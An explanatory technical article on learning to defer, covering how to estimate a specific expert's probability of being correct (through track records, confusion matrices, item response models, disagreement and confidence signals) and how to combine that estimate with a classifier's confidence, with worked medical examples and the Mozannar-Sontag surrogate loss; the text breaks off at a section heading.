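# Predicting whether a particular human expert will be right on a given case, and using the prediction to combine human and AI decisions

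## The probability that an expert is right, and how it decides who answers

Hospitals use AI models to read medical images, and social media platforms use them to find prohibited posts. People still do this work too, so a radiologist can read a scan that the model has read, and a content reviewer can judge a post that the model has flagged. When a classifier (the AI model that predicts the answer to a case) and a human expert are both available, some rule must determine whose answer is used. Deferral means handing the case to the expert and using the expert's answer. "Learning to defer" means training a system both to classify cases and to decide which ones to hand over.

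A good rule for deciding who answers a case needs both the probability that the classifier is right and the probability that this particular expert is right. Engineers have worked on estimating the first since the 1950s. The second is harder to estimate because people answer far fewer cases than machines do, differ from one another, and often have information that the computer doesn't.

### The correctness probability

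Let $x$ stand for everything the system has on record about a case, such as the image, the text or the laboratory values. Let $Y$ be the true answer and $M_e$ the answer that expert $e$ gives. The correctness probability of expert $e$ on case $x$ is

$$q_e(x) = P(M_e = Y \mid x).$$

The probability $q_e(x)$ can be read as the share of all cases with record $x$ that expert $e$ gets right. Since nobody observes $Y$ directly, researchers score experts against a reference label, an answer they treat as true, such as a biopsy result or a panel's agreed verdict.

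An expert's average accuracy is the average of $q_e(x)$ over all incoming cases. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of common cases and 70% of rare ones. If four cases in five are common, her average accuracy is 90%, which is too low for the common cases and too high for the rare ones.

The classifier's confidence also can't stand in for $q_e(x)$. That confidence, written $p(x)$, is the probability of the classifier's top answer and includes no information about the expert. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at spotting the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that kind, the model should answer even though its confidence is low.

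### When to defer

Suppose that every error costs the same and that asking the expert is free. If the classifier answers case $x$ with its top answer, the chance of an error is $1 - p(x)$. If the expert answers, it is $1 - q_e(x)$. The rule that makes the fewest errors picks the smaller of the two on each case, so it defers when

$$q_e(x) \ge p(x).$$

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that this rule is optimal when $p(x)$ is the true probability of the most likely answer. Some later papers use a strict inequality, which doesn't change accuracy because both choices are equally likely to be right in a tie.

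Take a case where the classifier's top answer has probability 0.75. Expert A has a correctness probability of 0.85 on it and expert B has 0.65. The case should go to A if A is on duty. If only B is there, the classifier should keep it. Over 100 such cases the classifier would get about 75 right, A about 85 and B about 65, so using A gains ten correct answers and using B loses ten. (With both on duty the choice of expert becomes a problem of its own.)

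The rule depends only on whether the expert's probability of being right is above or below 0.75. An estimate of 0.80 or 0.95 for A leads to the same decision as the correct 0.85, but an estimate of 0.74 does not. Errors in estimating $q_e(x)$ therefore matter when the expert and the classifier are almost equally likely to be right, or when the error is large enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

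Mozannar and Sontag account for the cost of experts' time by adding a charge $c(x)$ to every deferral, on a scale where the loss from one error counts as 1. The system then defers when $q_e(x) - c(x) \ge p(x)$. Suppose a wrong answer costs a clinic £1,000 and an expert's reading costs £50. Then $c = 0.05$, so the expert's probability of being right must be at least 0.80 instead of 0.75, and A still gets the case. Over 100 cases, A's ten extra correct answers save £10,000 and the readings cost £5,000. If a reading cost £150, the threshold would rise to 0.90 and the classifier would keep the case, even though A is more accurate. These calculations treat all errors as equally bad, but a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm, and weighting errors unequally changes the threshold again.

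### Why an expert can beat the best possible classifier

It may seem odd that $q_e(x)$ could ever exceed $p(x)$ when $p(x)$ belongs to the best possible classifier, the one that always gives the most probable answer for the record $x$. And if the expert works from the same record, it can't. In that situation the expert's answer depends on $x$ and on personal noise, and the correctness probability is

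$$q_e(x) = \sum_y P(M_e = y \mid x)\, P(Y = y \mid x),$$

a formula that Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the probabilities of the possible answers, and a weighted average cannot be larger than its largest member, which is $p(x)$. The most such an expert can do is tie. (Real classifiers fall short of the best possible one, so in practice an expert may beat them with no extra information at all.)

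Information outside the record, which Nalisnick and colleagues write as $z$, lifts the ceiling. An invented example shows how expert A could reach 0.85. The records of 100 emergency patients look identical, and 75 of the patients can safely go home. The best classifier sends all of them home and is right 75 times. A asks each patient about blood thinners. Of the 70 who don't take them, 65 can go home. Of the 30 who do, 20 need a bed. A discharges the 70, admits the 30, and is right 65 + 20 = 85 times.

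Real doctors seem to use information of this sort. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Guidelines recommend assessing such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford risk score, which is calculated from nine items including blood pressure and haemoglobin. Alur and colleagues paired patients who matched on all nine items, then examined the effect of swapping the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge them. If the doctors used only those nine items, swapping should help about as often as it hurts. Across 1,000 perfectly matched pairs, a swap would have made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in two. Chance alone would produce a result like that less than once in a thousand tries.

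Yet the same doctors were less accurate than the score. Their decisions were correct for 55% of patients, because they admitted 86% when only about 42% turned out to need it. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been correct for 79%. The doctors' higher admission rate did have a benefit, since they caught 99% of the patients who needed a bed, compared with 73% for the score at that cut-off. So an expert needs private information to beat the best possible classifier, but having it is far from enough. The score used nine numbers, and a classifier that read the whole health record would probably leave the doctors a smaller margin.

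The deferral rule cannot observe $z$ either, so it can only average over it. Suppose expert B, who is right on 65 cases in 100, has met the patient before in 40 of them and is right in 38 of those, but is right in only 27 of the other 60. Nothing in $x$ distinguishes the two groups, so the system compares B's 0.65 with the classifier's 0.75, keeps every case and gets 75 right. A rule with access to the record of earlier meetings would send B the 40 familiar patients and, if the classifier is equally accurate in both groups, would get 83 right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind remains, however good the estimate of $q_e(x)$, whenever the hidden information changes whether the expert or the classifier is more likely to be right. They also point out that as the human's expertise gets finer, the rule has to track it more finely, and a rule that tracked it completely might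 leave the human with nothing to add.

### From Chow's reject option to models of the human

The reject option, which lets a machine decline a case, goes back to Chow's work on pattern recognition, published in 1957 and 1970. Chow assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a fixed loss $c$ to a rejection. Under Chow's rule, the machine answers when $p(x)$, the probability that its answer is right, is above $1 - c$, and rejects otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-answer case with $c = 0.2$, where the machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between.

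Chow's rule has the same form as the deferral rule, with $1 - c$ in place of $q_e(x)$. In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) treat it as the special case where a fixed cost replaces an expert's known accuracy. With $c = 0.2$, the case with top probability 0.75 goes to whichever expert is next in line. Chow's rule would defer to either expert, even though expert A is more likely than the machine to be right on that case and expert B is less likely.

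Madras and colleagues started from this gap and coined the phrase "learning to defer". They replaced the constant penalty for rejecting a case with the actual loss of the person who receives it, and proved that this reduces to the older method when that loss is the same on every case. The system must therefore learn something about the human. Their experiments are weaker evidence than their argument because they used simulated experts, as real decisions were hard to obtain. One simulated expert was highly accurate, one was biased, and one was inconsistent across groups of people. Deferral that took these flaws into account gave more accurate or fairer results than plain rejection, which shows that the method works on flaws the experimenters built in.

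*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compared a classifier with real doctors on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the retina. Each test photograph had grades from many individual doctors and a reference grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. The share of individual doctors who disagreed with the reference grade was the human error rate for that photograph. Overall, the classifier had an error rate of about 4%, against 5.5% for the doctors, but the doctors were the safer choice on about 5% of the photographs.

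Raghu and colleagues then trained one small network to predict from the image where doctors would disagree and another to predict where the classifier would err. They ranked the photographs by the difference and gave the classifier those where its advantage was largest. The best division brought the error rate down to about 3.5%. Some of that gain came from freeing doctors from the easy photographs so that more of them could grade each hard one. Ranking by the classifier's uncertainty alone also beat full automation, but by a smaller margin. This is decent early evidence that predicting human error helps beyond using the machine's confidence alone, but the better ranking also used a better predictor of the machine's errors, so the model of human error can't account for all of the improvement. Ranking the photographs by the true error rates, which no working system could know in advance, gave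 a much better result still, so the main limit was the accuracy of the predictions.

The network's estimate, $q(x)$, still did not depend on the expert $e$, so it would have been the same for a retina specialist and a trainee.

Later work kept the inequality but changed how systems estimate its two sides. Mozannar and Sontag trained the classifier and deferral rule together, using a loss designed for this. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use the same comparison but let the expert's probability of being correct change over time. One of the four deferral models in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026), which uses real clinical data, still estimates expert correctness explicitly. Research on plain abstention has continued separately. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), which deals with ranking and recommendation, distinguishes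 abstention from learning to defer by what happens after the machine declines. In learning to defer, the case usually goes to a human whose performance the system models.

### Calibration and coverage

The inequality compares two probabilities, so both must be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. If a system assigns expert A a 0.85 probability of being right on each of 100 cases, A should get about 85 of them right. If A gets 70 right, the system is overconfident about A and will hand over cases that the classifier should have kept.

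The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) and the more recent introduction *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) both present it for a classifier's confidence in its own answers, and the same recipe works for an expert. Sort the $n$ cases into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by stated probability. In each bin, take the gap between the average stated probability, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and the share of cases that the expert got right, $\text{acc}(B_m)$. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

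$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a system estimates a 0.90 probability that the expert is right on each of 60 cases, and the expert gets 48 (80%) right. On another 40 cases it estimates 0.60, and the expert gets 26 (65%) right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the cases gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$, or 8%. Published values can be similar. In a simulation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) reports an ECE of 7.58% for an earlier method's estimate of expert correctness and 3.01% for its own.

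A system can easily get a low ECE with estimates that don't help decide who should answer. The radiologist from before is right on 95% of common cases, 70% of rare ones, and 90% overall, so a system that states 0.90 for every case has an ECE of zero. If she is paired with a classifier whose top answer always has probability 0.80, that system sends her every case, and 90 answers in 100 are right. With estimates that separated common cases from rare ones, it would leave the rare cases to the classifier and get 92 right. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that calibration is always relative to some grouping of the cases, and that the coarsest grouping puts them all together. For deferral, the grouping has to be fine enough to separate the cases where the human is better from those where the classifier is.

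Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides without an expert. If it decides 700 cases out of 1,000, coverage is 70%. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, pair coverage with the error rate on the cases the classifier decides. If it gets 679 of its 700 right, that error rate is 3%, however badly the experts do on the other 300. Deferral should be judged by the accuracy of the whole system, which is 93.4% if the experts get 255 of their 300 right.

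A higher penalty for using the expert's time raises coverage, because fewer cases go to the expert. Many departments would find it easier to say how many cases their staff can read than to set a penalty for each reading. For plain rejection, Franc and colleagues proved that fixing a penalty, a tolerated error rate or a coverage leads to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by the machine's risk of error and rejects those above a cutoff. When an expert takes the rejected cases, the natural ranking is by $q_e(x) - p(x)$. A department that can read 300 scans out of 1,000 would send its radiologist the 300 with the largest difference, or fewer if the difference turns negative before the 300th.

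## Predicting accuracy from past error rates, case difficulty and confidence

A department needs an estimate of $q_e(x)$ to rank its scans by $q_e(x) - p(x)$. The simplest estimate comes from the expert's past record. More elaborate methods also use the type of case, its difficulty, or signals from the expert such as stated confidence.

### One accuracy figure per expert

A system can estimate an expert's accuracy as the share of past cases she got right, using cases that have both her answer and a reference label. If a radiologist was right on 180 of 200, the system uses 0.90 for every future case. The threshold for deferring is then the same on every case, as in Chow's rule. The system can use this figure to tell good experts from poor ones, but not to tell the common scans a radiologist reads well from the rare ones she doesn't.

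A short record also makes an expert's accuracy hard to estimate. Someone who got 18 of 20 cases right scores 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. If the classifier's top answer has probability 0.80, 20 cases are too few to tell whether the expert or the classifier is more likely to be right. A standard remedy is to pull the estimate towards the group's average. If the group averages 80%, adding ten imaginary cases with eight right gives 26 right out of 30, or 0.87.

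Counting also needs reference labels. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate one reliability number per person without any. Their aim is to train a language model on labels from crowdworkers of uneven quality, and the reliability numbers are a by-product. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a blind guess. For a worker with reliability $r_e$ and a question with $K$ possible answers,

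$$P(M_e = y \mid x) = r_e\, P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - r_e}{K},$$

where $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for answer $y$. Suppose the model gives answer C a probability of 0.8 on a four-answer question. A worker with $r_e = 0.9$ should choose C with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1/4 = 0.745$. For a worker with $r_e = 0.1$ the figure is 0.305. Training adjusts the model and all the reliabilities together until the observed labels are as probable as possible. Workers whose labels keep departing from the pattern the model has picked up end with a low $r_e$, and their labels then have little influence.

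The method worked well for training on labels from real crowdworkers. On three datasets with workers of mixed quality, it had the best test accuracy in all 12 comparisons, beating the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels, which widens the differences in worker quality. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, the method made no difference.

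The reliability estimates are less useful for deferral. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested them on simulated annotators with accuracies of 90%, 50% and 10%, and they always ranked the annotators correctly. But on the four datasets with three or more possible answers, the estimates for the 50% annotator ranged from 0.33 to 0.82, and on the dataset with two possible answers, those for the 90% annotators were only 0.28 to 0.44. Part of the gap comes from the formula, since a worker with $r_e = 0$ still guesses right one time in $K$. A correct ranking is enough for deciding whose labels to trust, but the deferral rule compares $q_e(x)$ with $p(x)$, so the values must be accurate too. Ghiasvand and colleagues advise against using $r_e$ as a calibrated accuracy.

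### A confusion matrix for each expert

Many experts are better at recognising some diseases than others. A confusion matrix records, for each true class, how often the expert gives each possible answer. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates observers' confusion matrices when nobody knows the true answers.

When reference labels exist, the entries in a person's confusion matrix can be estimated by counting. If a doctor calls 45 of 50 true melanomas "melanoma", her accuracy on that class is 0.9. But ten classes need 100 entries, and rare classes have few cases. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) therefore start from a prior matrix that assumes the person is equally accurate on every class, at the level of the classifier's own training accuracy. They then update the matrix with each observed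 answer. They found that as few as ten labelled examples were enough to merge a person's answer with the AI's probabilities. Their image tasks had ten and sixteen classes, so after ten examples most of the matrix must still come from the prior, and the result is close to a single accuracy figure.

The true class is unknown when the system has to decide who answers. The classifier does supply a probability for each class, so the system can average the expert's class accuracies using those probabilities as weights:

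$$q_e(x) = \sum_k P(Y = k \mid x)\, P(M_e = k \mid Y = k).$$

Suppose the classifier gives three diseases probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert's accuracies on them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Then

$$q_e(x) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.77.$$

The classifier's best answer has a probability of 0.6, so the case goes to the expert. If the classifier's probabilities were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 instead, the expert's estimated chance of being right would be 0.57, and the case would stay with the classifier. Unlike a single accuracy figure, this estimate can vary from case to case. But the classifier's probabilities have to be calibrated, because overconfidence distorts both the expert's estimated chance of being right and the classifier's own.

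The formula assumes that the expert's errors depend only on the true class, so she must be equally likely to miss any melanoma. Suppose that her 0.9 accuracy on the first disease averages 0.98 on clear scans, which make up four-fifths of the cases, and 0.58 on blurred ones. If the scan above is blurred, her probability of being right falls from 0.77 to 0.58, even if blur has no effect on the other two diseases. That is just below the classifier's 0.6, so the correct decision changes from deferring to her to using the classifier's prediction. Classifiers also tend to have low confidence on blurred scans, so these are often the cases considered for deferral.

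The assumption also implies that the expert has information she may not have. An expert who works from the same record as the best possible classifier can't beat it, yet the formula gave her 0.77 against the classifier's 0.6. This is because the formula treats her answer as new evidence about the true class, unrelated to whatever made the classifier unsure. That may be roughly right for a doctor who examines the patient, but it is optimistic for one who looks at the same image.

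How badly the assumption fails varies by task. Kerrigan and colleagues found that human and model predictions were only weakly dependent, given the true class, in two collections of everyday photographs labelled by people. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear counterexample from medicine. A panel of doctors agreed that two photographs of the back of the eye showed no diabetic retinopathy. Before the discussion, every doctor had given the first photograph that grade, but the grades for the second varied widely. A confusion matrix has only one row for healthy eyes, so it can't represent this difference.

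### Ability and difficulty

Educational testing has dealt with variation in difficulty since at least the 1960s. Item response models give every test taker an ability and every question a difficulty, and estimate both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, apply the standard versions to people who label data. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

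$$q_e(x) = \sigma(\theta_e - d_x), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where $\theta_e$ is the expert's ability, $d_x$ is the difficulty of the case, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. An expert with ability 2 has a probability of 0.88 on a case of difficulty 0 and 0.62 on a case of difficulty 1.5. With ability 1 the figures are 0.73 and 0.38.

Two extensions make the curve more flexible. One multiplies $\theta_e - d_x$ by a positive number for each case, called its discrimination, which sets how sharply the case separates strong experts from weak ones. The other adds a floor for lucky guesses, so that someone with no ability can still be right one time in five on a five-answer question.

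None of these versions can describe two specialists with opposite strengths. Suppose expert A is right on 90% of chest scans and 60% of bone scans, while expert B is right on 60% of chest scans and 90% of bone scans. In the Rasch model, the gap between their log-odds of being right is $\theta_A - \theta_B$ on every case, but the gap needs to be about +1.8 for chest scans and about −1.8 for bone scans. With equal numbers of each, the model does best by giving A and B the same ability and predicting 75% for both on every scan. A system that relies on these predictions has no basis for choosing between the two, so it gets about 750 of 1,000 scans right, whereas sending each scan to the right specialist would get 900. Adding discrimination and guessing doesn't help, because they can change the size of the gap but not its sign, so the model still predicts that the expert with the higher ability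 is at least as good on every case.

Wullschleger and colleagues partly fix this with a variant that combines item response with the confusion matrix. It adjusts each person's ability for each true class, so A could be rated higher on pneumonia and B on fractures. This works if their strengths depend on the diagnosis, but if A is better with children and B with adults, and both see the same diseases, the adjustments don't capture the difference.

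The models were tested on six datasets with real annotators and known reference labels. On most of them, estimates of annotator ability and case difficulty made without the reference labels correlated highly with estimates made using the labels, although abilities and difficulties seemed harder to recover as the models gained parameters.

*Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) fits a logistic model of this kind to a much larger dataset, about 3.2 million mammography examinations from Sweden, England and Norway, each read by two radiologists. The model gives each radiologist two numbers, one for the tendency to recall women who have cancer and one for the tendency to recall women who don't, and gives each examination a random effect. Fitting it requires data on how often paired radiologists disagree,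 because the rate at which each radiologist recalls healthy women doesn't show how much the examinations vary. If a few scans look suspicious to everyone, false alarms fall on the same women, and pairs disagree less than they would if the alarms were random.

The fitted model reproduced the radiologists' individual rates almost perfectly (correlations of at least 0.969), but this is a weak test because the model has a parameter for each of those rates. A more informative test is how well it predicted how often pairs would disagree. Those predictions correlated with the observed rates at 0.71 or better for women without cancer and 0.53 or better for women with cancer, who were much rarer. Gommers and colleagues then simulated different ways to pair the radiologists. Pairing those with similar false-alarm rates reduced the share of healthy women flagged by at least one reader, from 4.74% to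 4.50% in Sweden, without significantly changing the number of cancers found.

The model estimates how much mammograms vary in difficulty, but not how difficult the next one is, which limits its use for deferral. Standard item response models have the same limitation, because they estimate a case's difficulty from the answers people have already given to it. A new case has no answers, so a deferral system must predict its difficulty from the record $x$.

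### Predicting disagreement from the image

Raghu and colleagues trained a network to do nearly that. Their dataset consisted of retinal photographs, most with one to three grades from individual doctors on a five-point scale of diabetic retinopathy. For more than a fifth of the photographs the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a referral. As a measure of disagreement, Raghu and colleagues used the chance that two grades drawn at random from a photograph's own grades (with replacement) would differ:

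$$U(x) = 1 - \sum_l \hat{p}_l(x)^2,$$

where $\hat{p}_l(x)$ is the share of doctors who gave grade $l$. Grades of 2, 2 and 3 give $1 - (4/9 + 1/9) = 0.44$. Photographs above 0.3 counted as high disagreement, and the network learned to pick them out from the image alone.

Another way to estimate disagreement is to train a classifier to predict the distribution of grades and measure how spread out its prediction is. Raghu and colleagues prove that this overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that the classifier lacks. For example, a photograph might fit two medical histories equally well, and doctors who know the history might all choose grade 2 for one and grade 3 for the other. A classifier given only the photograph should predict an even split between 2 and 3, which looks like frequent disagreement even though the doctors never disagree. A network trained on disagreement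 itself would learn the correct value of zero.

In practice the direct method did modestly better. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random high-disagreement photograph above a random low-disagreement one, was 78.1%, compared with 73.4% for the classifier from earlier work and 76.6% for a strengthened version of that classifier.

Low disagreement can mean that most doctors are right or that most are wrong. If the only possible answers are yes and no, and a share $s$ of doctors is right, the chance that two of them disagree is $2s(1-s)$, which is 0.18 whether 90% or 10% are right. When every doctor makes the same mistake, disagreement is zero, so a system that used disagreement to choose cases for deferral would treat the case as safe to defer. Doctors can share a mistake because they trained on the same textbook examples or because the disease isn't visible in the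 image.

Raghu and colleagues ran a further test on a smaller set of photographs with reliable reference grades. Each photograph had a grade that three doctors had agreed on after discussion, and usually more than ten individual grades, mostly from specialists. The best direct network had an AUC of 81.0% for predicting whether the majority of individual grades differed from the agreed grade, against 79.0% for the best classifier-based score. They also ranked the photographs by the share of doctors who differed from the agreed grade, which is the average doctor's error rate on that photograph. The network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with this ranking. Counting how many of five of the doctors were wrong gave about the same correlation. On retinal photographs, disagreement between doctors is therefore a fairly good stand-in for error, and a hospital can measure it without an expert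 panel.

The network's score for a case is still the same for every doctor, and it ranks cases by difficulty rather than giving the probability that a doctor is right. Estimating $q_e(x)$ requires a network trained on correctness and given information about the expert.

### Confidence, response time and experience

An expert's stated confidence and response time reflect her reaction to the particular case, which none of the models above include. Both are available only after she has read the case, so they can't help decide whether to send it to her. They can help decide whether to accept her answer or get a second opinion.

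*Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma Detection* (Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues, 2025) has some of the best recent data, with 2,445 readings of facial skin lesions by 157 dermatologists and residents. The doctors worked from magnified photographs, and their readings were checked against a laboratory diagnosis. They were right about whether a lesion was malignant 78% of the time when they were confident and 61% when they weren't. Their difficulty ratings predicted accuracy slightly better, since they were right on 82% of the lesions they found easy and 63% of those they found difficult.

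Both signals are useful, but confident answers are still wrong more than one time in five, so they should rarely override other evidence. Confidence also predicts accuracy better for some doctors than for others. On the harder task of naming one of six diagnoses, doctors with more than eight years' practice were right 55% of the time when confident and 37% when not. For those with less than a year, the figures were 47% and 44%, so their confidence was almost no help in predicting whether they were right.

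*Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern within individuals. In the study, 67 medical students, residents and board-certified dermatologists viewed 50 clinical photographs, chose one of three diagnoses for each and stated their confidence. Helm and colleagues measured how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using the gamma correlation, which is 0 when confidence carries no information and 1 when the separation is perfect. Gamma averaged 0.35 for dermatologists, 0.23 for residents and 0.07 for students. A gamma of 0.35 means that, if we take one right and one wrong answer with different stated confidence, the right one has the higher confidence about two times in three.

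The dermatologists' accuracy varied more with response time, from 80% on their fastest answers to 50% on their slowest. The residents' accuracy varied less, and on their slowest answers they did slightly better than the dermatologists, at 57%. The study was small and used photographs without patient histories, so these percentages may not hold in a clinic. A slow answer is probably more a sign of a hard case than a cause of error, but a predictor can use response time either way.

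Outside dermatology, the evidence that confidence predicts accuracy is weaker. *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims* (2025) reports correlations of 0.13 to 0.42 between confidence and diagnostic score in three groups of general practice supervisors and residents. None was statistically significant, but the groups had only 19 to 39 members. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians' confidence in the notes they drafted did not predict how complete independent raters judged the notes to be. The confidence of nurse practitioners and physician assistants was a better predictor. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) compared confidence with correctness on two genetic tasks. The correlations were highest when people had an AI assistant, at 0.34 on one task and 0.21 on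 the other. On the task with the 0.34 correlation, the Brier score (the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome) was 0.246, only slightly better than the 0.25 a person would get by always saying 50%.

Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy on particular kinds of case. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) compares confidence ratings on a ten-point scale with accuracy on seven cases. On one case, 70% of participants were right and their average confidence was 7.2. On another, only 35% were right, but average confidence was still 6.3. A system that relied on those ratings would accept wrong answers to the second case about as readily as right answers to the first.

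Some errors in stated confidence can be corrected. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of their answers were either 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The study's fitted curve implies that when they said 95%, the cells were cancerous a little over 70% of the time. With enough of a person's past answers, a system could use such a curve to convert her 95% to about 70%. This would correct the level of her confidence but wouldn't make it better at distinguishing her right answers from her wrong ones.

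An expert's years of experience are available before she has judged any cases, but the evidence conflicts on whether they predict accuracy. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), readers with more years in neuroradiology were clearly more accurate. But among the doctors whom Cartocci and colleagues tested, those with less than a year's practice were right on 71.4% of lesions and those with more than eight years on 71.1%. The share of readings they felt confident in rose from 28% in the least experienced group to 65% in the most experienced. Even where experience does predict accuracy, it gives only one number per person, so it is best used as a starting estimate until the expert has a track record.

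## Training a classifier and a correctness estimate together

A neural network can learn from an expert's track record which kinds of case she gets right. The same network can also learn to classify the cases, so that one model estimates both $p(x)$ and $q_e(x)$ for the comparison. Much of the research on learning to defer trains classification and the correctness estimate together in this way for a single expert. The subscript $e$ is then unnecessary, and $q(x)$ is the probability that she is correct.

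### One extra output for deferral

Every training example needs a case $x$, its reference label $y$ and the expert's answer $m$. A hospital could collect such examples from old scans, with the radiologist's reading as $m$ and a later biopsy result as $y$.

A classifier for $K$ classes normally outputs $K$ scores, $g_1(x), \dots, g_K(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest score. Mozannar and Sontag add one more score, $g_\perp(x)$, for deferral. The system passes the case to the expert when $g_\perp(x)$ is at least as high as every class score.

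Ideally, training would minimise the number of wrong final answers, counting the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the rest. But that count changes in jumps as the scores change, and Cao and colleagues note that minimising it directly is NP-hard even in simple settings. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. Mozannar and Sontag's version starts by turning the $K+1$ scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, using the softmax function:

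$$s_i(x) = \frac{\exp(g_i(x))}{\sum_{j} \exp(g_j(x))},$$

where $j$ runs over all the classes and the deferral option. The loss on one example is then

$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\log s_y(x) - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log s_\perp(x),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[m = y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if she was wrong.

The term $-\log s_y(x)$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classification, which shrinks as the output for the reference label grows. The other term shrinks as the deferral output grows, but it applies only to cases the expert got right. On a case she got wrong, the network learns only to classify. On a case she got right, the loss for that case alone is lowest when the outputs for the reference label and for deferral are each 0.5, because all the outputs must sum to 1. The loss doesn't depend on which wrong answer she gave, so training requires only a record of whether she was right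 on each case.

### Why the deferral output is not the correctness probability

Many training cases look alike to the network, so what matters is the average loss over all cases with the same record $x$. Write $\eta_k(x)$ for the true probability of class $k$. The average loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k(x) \log s_k(x) - q(x) \log s_\perp(x).$$

This is a weighted sum of logarithms. When the outputs must sum to 1, such a sum is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight. The class weights $\eta_k(x)$ sum to 1 and the deferral weight adds $q(x)$, so the total is $1 + q(x)$ and the best outputs are

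$$s_k(x) = \frac{\eta_k(x)}{1 + q(x)}, \qquad s_\perp(x) = \frac{q(x)}{1 + q(x)}.$$

Dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change which is largest, so the network defers exactly when $q(x)$ is at least as large as the highest class probability, which is the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is therefore consistent, meaning that its minimiser, given enough data and a flexible enough model, also makes the fewest errors. It was the first consistent loss for deferral with more than two classes.

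The deferral output itself is not $q(x)$, however. Take expert A from the earlier example, with a correctness probability of 0.85 on a case where the two possible answers have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The ideal outputs are 0.405 and 0.135 for the classes and 0.459 for deferral. The case goes to A, as it should, but anyone who read 0.459 as her chance of being right would think her worse than a coin toss. To recover $q(x)$, we have to solve for it:

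$$q(x) = \frac{s_\perp(x)}{1 - s_\perp(x)}.$$

If $s_\perp(x)$ is above 0.5, the estimated probability is above 1. An output of 0.55 gives 1.22, and 0.9 gives 9. The conversion also magnifies small errors in the output. Around $q = 0.85$ it multiplies them by about 3.4, so an output that is 0.02 too high turns 0.85 into 0.92.

Verma and Nalisnick, who identified the problem in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, illustrate it with an expert who is always right and two equally likely classes that the classifier can't tell apart. Here $q = 1$, so the ideal outputs are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Outputs like 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 would seem more natural for a useless classifier and a perfect expert. They lead to the same decision, but the conversion turns 0.98 into 49. Verma and Nalisnick suspect that training often ends with such outputs, which lead to good decisions without minimising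 the loss.

An inflated estimate does harm when the system subtracts the cost of the expert's time, ranks cases by $q(x) - p(x)$, or tells a clinician how likely the final answer is to be wrong, but it may do none if the system only picks the largest output.

### A separate output for correctness

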